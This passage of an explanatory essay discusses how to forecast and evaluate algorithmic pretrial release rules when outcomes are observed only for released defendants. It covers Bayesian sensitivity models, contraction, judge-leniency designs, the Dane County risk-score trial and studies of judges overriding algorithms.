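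The preprint also uses the model to ask which defendants bail affects most. For any group G, one can compare a rule that sets bail only for that group with a rule that releases everyone:

effect of bail in G = [V(bail for G only) − V(release everyone)] / share of defendants in G

If a group makes up 20% of defendants, and setting bail only for that group would lower the overall FTA rate by two percentage points, then it would lower the group's own rate by ten points. In the real data, every group's estimated effect was larger under the Bayesian model than under ignorability. The effect also varied widely, with bail reducing FTA by almost 20 percentage points more among people who had missed court three or more times than among those who never had. Some of that reduction comes from keeping people in jail, so it does not show that the prospect of losing money makes people return to court.

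### Whether hidden information spoils the rule itself

So far, the rule has been fixed and only the forecast has been uncertain. But the rule itself depends on risk estimates, which are based on data about the people whom judges chose to release. If hidden information distorts those estimates, the rule might release the wrong people.

Some distortions do no harm when a rule depends only on how defendants rank by risk. If every estimate is four-fifths of the true risk, a rule that sets bail for the riskiest 10% of defendants still picks the same people. But a rule that releases everyone with an estimated risk of 10% or less would release people whose true risk is as high as 12.5%. Jung and colleagues therefore suggest that a court specify what share of defendants should face bail rather than set a risk cutoff, especially when resources are limited.

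A distortion is dangerous when it changes how defendants rank by risk. In the preprint's example, young defendants appear to have a 5% risk of missing court but actually have a 17% risk, compared with 10% for old defendants. If a court wanted to release half of all defendants, it would release the young ones, and 17% of them would miss court. Releasing the old ones instead would reduce that to 10%.

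Jung and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions. Suppose that the log-odds of FTA after release within each group i follow a bell curve with mean θᵢ and standard deviation σ, and that σ is the same for every group. Judges see each person's true risk R, measured in log-odds, and release everyone below a fixed threshold s. The average risk among those released is then

E(R | R < s) = θ − σ · φ(b) / Φ(b), where b = (s − θ) / σ

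Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at b, and Φ is the area under it to the left of b. The preprint's Proposition 1 states that this average rises whenever θ rises. The proof differentiates the formula with respect to θ, which gives

Var(R | R < s) / σ²

Both variances are positive, so the slope is positive. Judges' selection makes every group look safer than it is, but a riskier group still looks riskier than a safer one. (The proposition concerns average log-odds, while court records show failure rates. The ranking carries over, because with equal spreads a higher θ shifts the whole distribution of released people upward.)

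A numerical example shows why the equal spread matters. Let judges release everyone with log-odds below −1, which corresponds to a risk of about 27%:

| Group | Average log-odds, everyone | Spread (σ) | Average log-odds, released only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer group | −2 | 1 | −2.29 |
| Riskier group, same spread | −1 | 1 | −1.80 |
| Riskier group, double the spread | −1 | 2 | −2.60 |

With equal spreads, the gap between the groups shrinks by about half, but their order stays the same. When the riskier group has double the spread, judges release only its unusually safe members, so it looks like the safer group. The same problem arises with the young defendants in the preprint's example, whose risks range from 5% to 20%, while all the old defendants have a risk of 10%. The proposition also assumes that judges measure risk perfectly and all apply the same threshold, which Jung and colleagues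 present as an approximation.

They then checked the ranking in the synthetic court. For each of the three sets of visible features, they built one family of rules from the defendants whom the synthetic judges released, as a real analyst would have to. They built a second family from the outcomes all defendants would have if released, including those who had faced bail, which gives the best possible ranking with those features. The true FTA rates of the two families, plotted against the share of defendants released, formed almost identical curves in all three cases.

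Ranking by age alone leaves little room for error, so it is not very surprising that this version gives the closest match. The version with prior FTAs is more informative because that feature strongly affects both the judges' decisions and the outcomes. But the synthetic judges decide partly at random, so they release some high-risk people in every group. Real judges who acted on accurate private knowledge would give the analyst a more selective set of released defendants. The simulation also can't test a rule that uses all 64 features, as the real ones do, because no information in the synthetic court is hidden from an analyst who sees all 64.

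## What judge assignment, trials and courts in practice add to the forecast

The synthetic tests could not show how much real judges know, but the large differences between real judges provide some evidence. In the checklist paper's data, some judges released more than 90% of their defendants and others only 50%. If a court assigns cases at random, strict and lenient judges see the same mix of people, so comparing their results shows what happens when a court releases more defendants. The comparison doesn't require a model of what the judges noticed.

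### One forecast per judge

Jung and colleagues made a simple check of this kind by forecasting the FTA rate under the two-feature rule separately for each judge's cases, using a direct outcome model to fill in the missing outcomes. The forecasts all fell between about 12% and 14%, including those for some judges who had agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of their cases, where most of the outcomes were observed. If hidden information mattered much, one would expect the forecasts to vary with how often a judge agreed with the rule.

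The check makes a very large error unlikely, but it can't show whether the rule would do better than the judges' 13.3%. For a judge with 1,000 cases, chance alone can move an FTA rate near 13% up or down by about two percentage points, so a slight trend could easily go unnoticed. Suppose the forecasts averaged 12.5% for judges who agreed with the rule 60% of the time and 13.0% for those who agreed 80% of the time. A straight line through those two points reaches 13.5% at full agreement, where no outcomes have to be estimated. That is above 13.3%, so the forecast improvement would be gone. Errors for people newly released and people newly facing bail can also offset each other, so a judge's forecast can look steady even when both parts are wrong.

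### Contraction

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues introduced contraction, a method that avoids filling in outcomes. It starts with the judge who released the largest share of defendants and uses the algorithm to make that judge's decisions stricter.

Suppose a lenient judge receives 1,000 cases at random, releases 900 people and detains 100. Of the 900, 108 fail to appear. A court wants to know how an algorithm would perform if it released 80% of defendants. An analyst ranks the 900 by the algorithm's risk estimate and counts the riskiest 100 as detained. If 30 of those had failed to appear, 78 failures remain among the 800 people still released, which is 7.8% of all 1,000 cases. A second judge, who released 800 of 1,000 randomly assigned defendants, had 95 failures, or 9.5%. Based only on observed outcomes, the algorithm's failure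 rate is 1.7 points lower.

The lenient judge's private knowledge about the 900 isn't a problem here, because their outcomes are on record. But the method depends on cases being assigned to judges at random, since otherwise the lenient judge might have had easier cases. It also can't evaluate a release rate above the lenient judge's, which is 90% in this example.

Contraction keeps the lenient judge's 100 detentions, so it tests the algorithm as an addition to that judge's decisions. Used alone, the algorithm might release some of those 100 people. If it would release 40 of them, its FTA rate could lie anywhere in a range four percentage points wide, depending on how many of those 40 failed to appear.

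Bail is a further difficulty for contraction, which assumes that people who are not released cannot fail to appear. In the records that Goel and colleagues used, 9% of people with bail set missed court. If the lenient judge released someone whom the rule would require to post bail, contraction provides no outcome for that person under bail. A strict judge's records could help with those cases.

Contraction looks feasible for the release half of the bail forecast if the court assigned cases more or less at random. The two-feature rule would release 79% of defendants, some judges released more than that, and 23 judges handled at least 1,000 cases each. The Bayesian model has no term for which judge heard a case, so it does not use this evidence.

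### Judges as an instrument

Later researchers treat the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, something that affects the outcome only by changing the decision. That assumption could fail if, for example, lenient judges also explained court dates more carefully. Many such analyses also assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. This fails when judges differ in skill as well as leniency.

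Chen, Li and Mao, in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers* (2025), work out when differences between decision-makers determine a prediction model's error rate exactly, and derive bounds for when they do not. Similar bounds arise in the contraction example, where the lenient judge's records imply that the FTA rate would be between 10.8% and 20.8% if the court released everybody. The lower figure assumes that none of the 100 detained people would have missed court, and the upper assumes that all would have.

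To get a single figure, an analyst has to extrapolate. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see failure rates of 10%, 11% and 12% among the people they release, a straight line through these points reaches 13% at a release rate of 100%. That is the estimated average risk of all defendants. It implies that the last tenth, whom even the most lenient judge would hold, would fail 22% of the time. If risk rises more steeply than the line suggests, the estimate is too low. The analyst has replaced an assumption about hidden information with one about the shape of a curve, which is easier to defend if some judges release nearly everyone.

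Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate average misconduct risk separately for white and Black defendants. Those averages let them separate differences in risk from differences in treatment. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of judges' decisions: judges released white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct at different rates. A court could use similar estimates to check an algorithm's forecast for each group.

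### A Bayesian model that includes the judge

*Evaluating Decision Makers over Selectively Labeled Data* (2020), by Riku Laine, Antti Hyttinen and Michael Mathioudakis, combines judge leniency with a Bayesian model much like Goel and colleagues'. Both models have a hidden score that can only push the decision and the outcome in one direction, but Laine and colleagues give each judge a separate intercept in the equation for the decision, which represents that judge's leniency.

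This lets the data help determine how strong the hidden information is. Among defendants with identical files, if judges act on accurate private knowledge, those released by lenient judges will fail more often than those released by strict judges, because strict judges release only the defendants who seem safest. The two rates will match if the private knowledge is worthless. Goel and colleagues' model does not use this comparison, which is one reason it depends so heavily on its priors.

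Laine, Hyttinen and Mathioudakis compared their Bayesian method with contraction on ten synthetic datasets. Each had 5,000 cases split evenly among 50 judges, whose release rates ranged from 10% to 90%. In the basic setting, both methods followed the true failure rates closely, but contraction's estimates varied considerably more. When no judge released more than half of defendants, only the Bayesian method could estimate failure rates at higher release rates, though it was less accurate at the highest ones. The Bayesian method remained accurate when the hidden factor mattered five times as much as the recorded one.

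They then used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with simulated judges who decided according to COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Contraction's errors grew as they divided the cases among more judges, because the most lenient judge then had fewer cases.

These tests favour the Bayesian model. Contraction has very little data when a lenient judge has only 100 cases, and busy real judges have many more. The synthetic outcomes also came from the same kind of equation the model assumes. Even so, adding judges to the bail model seems the most promising way to reduce its dependence on priors, and it requires only one more column in the data.

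### A trial of risk scores in Wisconsin

Judge comparisons still use decisions that people made without the proposed algorithm. A randomised trial can measure what happens once a judge sees its output. The first such trial of an algorithmic risk score tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of FTA, new crime and new violent crime. A formula then combines the scores with local considerations to recommend cash bail or a signature bond, the county's name for RoR.

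Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation. Assignment ran for 30 months from the middle of 2017. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 defendants and found little overall effect. The judge released 705 of 943 defendants on a signature bond without the printout, and 705 of 948 with it. The failure-to-appear rates were 29.3% without the printout and 29.7% with it.

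The judge could have released the same number of people but made better decisions by choosing them more carefully. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who then offends or misses court, or sets bail for someone who would have done neither if released. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly, but randomisation makes it possible to compare how often it happens in each group. Both groups contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released, so if the judge releases fewer of them in one group, the judge must have set bail for more of them there.

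The counts for FTA in Imai and colleagues' paper show how this works:

| Share of all cases in the group | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Released, missed court | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| Released, attended court | 51.6% | 51.1% |

With scores, mistaken releases rose by 0.2 points. The share of people who were released and attended court fell by 0.6 points (before rounding), so unnecessary bail must have risen by 0.6. Total errors therefore rose by about 0.8 points, well within the margin of error of about seven points either way.

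Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated data and a more refined estimator, and found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions when the outcome was new crime. In a longer preprint with the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported the same for failure to appear (FTA). They describe the data update as slight, but it changed the FTA rate from 29% to 18%. They call the results an illustration of their method because the data are still interim.

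They also asked how the algorithm would have done alone. This has no exact answer, because nobody knows how people would have behaved if the algorithm recommended release and the judge set bail. Such cases made up 9.4% of the group without scores and 7.4% of the group with them, few enough to give useful bounds. The algorithm alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge did. For new crime, the judge's decisions were preferable if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that the comparison was ambiguous, and at no weighting they tried was the algorithm clearly better. (Llama 3, an open-weight language model that is now several generations old, also did worse than the judge.)

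The judge's response to the scores may be the most useful finding for a court that has a policy-value forecast. The algorithm recommended bail in about 36% of cases. The judge set bail in 25.2% of cases without the scores and 25.6% with them. Disagreement with the recommendation fell only from 30.1% to 24.5%. Even a perfect forecast of the algorithm's policy value would have poorly predicted what happened when the county introduced the algorithm, because the policy value assumes that the judge always follows its recommendations.

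### When judges override the algorithm

Overrides could improve on a rule if judges notice things that the rule cannot use. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether overrides did so in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to adopt a pretrial risk score. They compared the rate of pretrial misconduct (FTA or new arrest) under each judge with the rate the algorithm would achieve if it released the same share of defendants. If the release rates differed, a judge could look less accurate just for wanting to release more people than the algorithm does.

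To find the algorithm's rate, they took all the defendants below a given risk score and looked at how misconduct varied between lenient and strict judges. They then extrapolated to a judge who would release everyone in that group. They repeated this for many cutoffs, so that each judge had a match. Their approach relies on the extrapolation, but it doesn't require judges to be equally skilled. The results were similar with several ways of extrapolating and when they counted only failures to appear.

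Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

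Angelova and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the Dane County trial, where the algorithm alone looked worse than the judge, but much of the difference may come from the release rate. The Dane County algorithm was stricter than the judge and so made more unnecessary bail recommendations, whereas Angelova and colleagues' comparison in the mid-Atlantic city removes differences in strictness. An algorithm can rank defendants well even if its cutoff for recommending bail is badly chosen.

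The override results also bear on the Bayesian model's assumption that hidden information always points towards higher risk when judges set bail. If most judges' private impressions are noise, the true confounding may be weak and the model's bands wider than necessary. But a few judges seem to have useful private knowledge, so a court would be unwise to assume there is none. The judges in the override data also saw a risk score before deciding, unlike those in Goel and colleagues' data, as far as the papers describe them.

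In the checklist paper, Jung and colleagues accept that the law may require overrides and suggest that courts try to limit them to exceptional cases. A court that expects frequent overrides should forecast the combined result of the rule and the overrides. It could start by assuming that judges accept only, say, a fifth of the changes the rule recommends, since disagreement fell by roughly that proportion in Dane County.

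### Using a band to decide

A cautious court would compare the unfavourable end of the band with its current FTA rate, and consider only rules that release at least as many people as judges do now. Suppose judges release 69% of defendants and 13.3% fail to appear, and the model gives these invented bands for three rules:

| Release rate under the rule | 95% band for FTA | What the court might do |
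|---|---|---|
| 74% | 11.9% to 12.9% | Adopt, subject to the checks below |
| 80% | 12.7% to 13.8% | Run a pilot |
| 92% | 14.6% to 16.9% | Reject, unless fewer bail orders justify more missed dates |

The first rule releases more people, and even the top of its range for the failure-to-appear (FTA) rate is below the current rate. The second rule might raise or lower the FTA rate. At the unfavourable end of its range, 5 more defendants per 1,000 would fail to appear, in return for 110 fewer bail orders. Some courts would accept that trade without a pilot.

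The current rate should come from the same cases as the band. In a sample of 10,000, chance can shift an FTA rate by about 0.7 points, enough to reverse a close comparison. The court should also ask for the band with the assumed confounding doubled. If the first rule's band then rises above 13.3%, the rule needs a pilot.

A pilot could use case numbers, as Dane County did, to decide which defendants the new rule applies to. It would need about 4,400 defendants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change from a 13% FTA rate. Detecting a change of 0.3 points, the improvement forecast for the two-feature rule, would take nearly 200,000 in each. A realistic pilot could therefore detect a large rise in the FTA rate but would be too small to confirm the forecast improvement. It would also show how often judges override the rule, which old records can't show.

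People may also change their behaviour once a rule is in force. Under the two-feature rule, a 40-year-old who has missed court once would still qualify for release. If defendants learn this, some may take their first court date less seriously. Judges might respond by setting higher bail for the people the rule does not release, so that more of them stay in jail. The old records come from a time when defendants and judges had no such rule to react to.

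The FTA rate also leaves out most of the harm that bail does. A person who stays in jail and loses a job counts as a success because they did not miss court. The court would have to count days in jail and money paid to bondsmen separately.

An overall rate can also hide large changes for particular groups. Judges now release about 70% of defendants aged 18 to 20 with one prior FTA, but the two-feature rule would set bail for every defendant in that group. It would release everyone over 50 with two or more prior FTAs, a group in which judges now release about a third. The Bayesian model can produce a band for each group, though the bands for small groups will be wide. Judges may also apply the same advice unevenly. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores.
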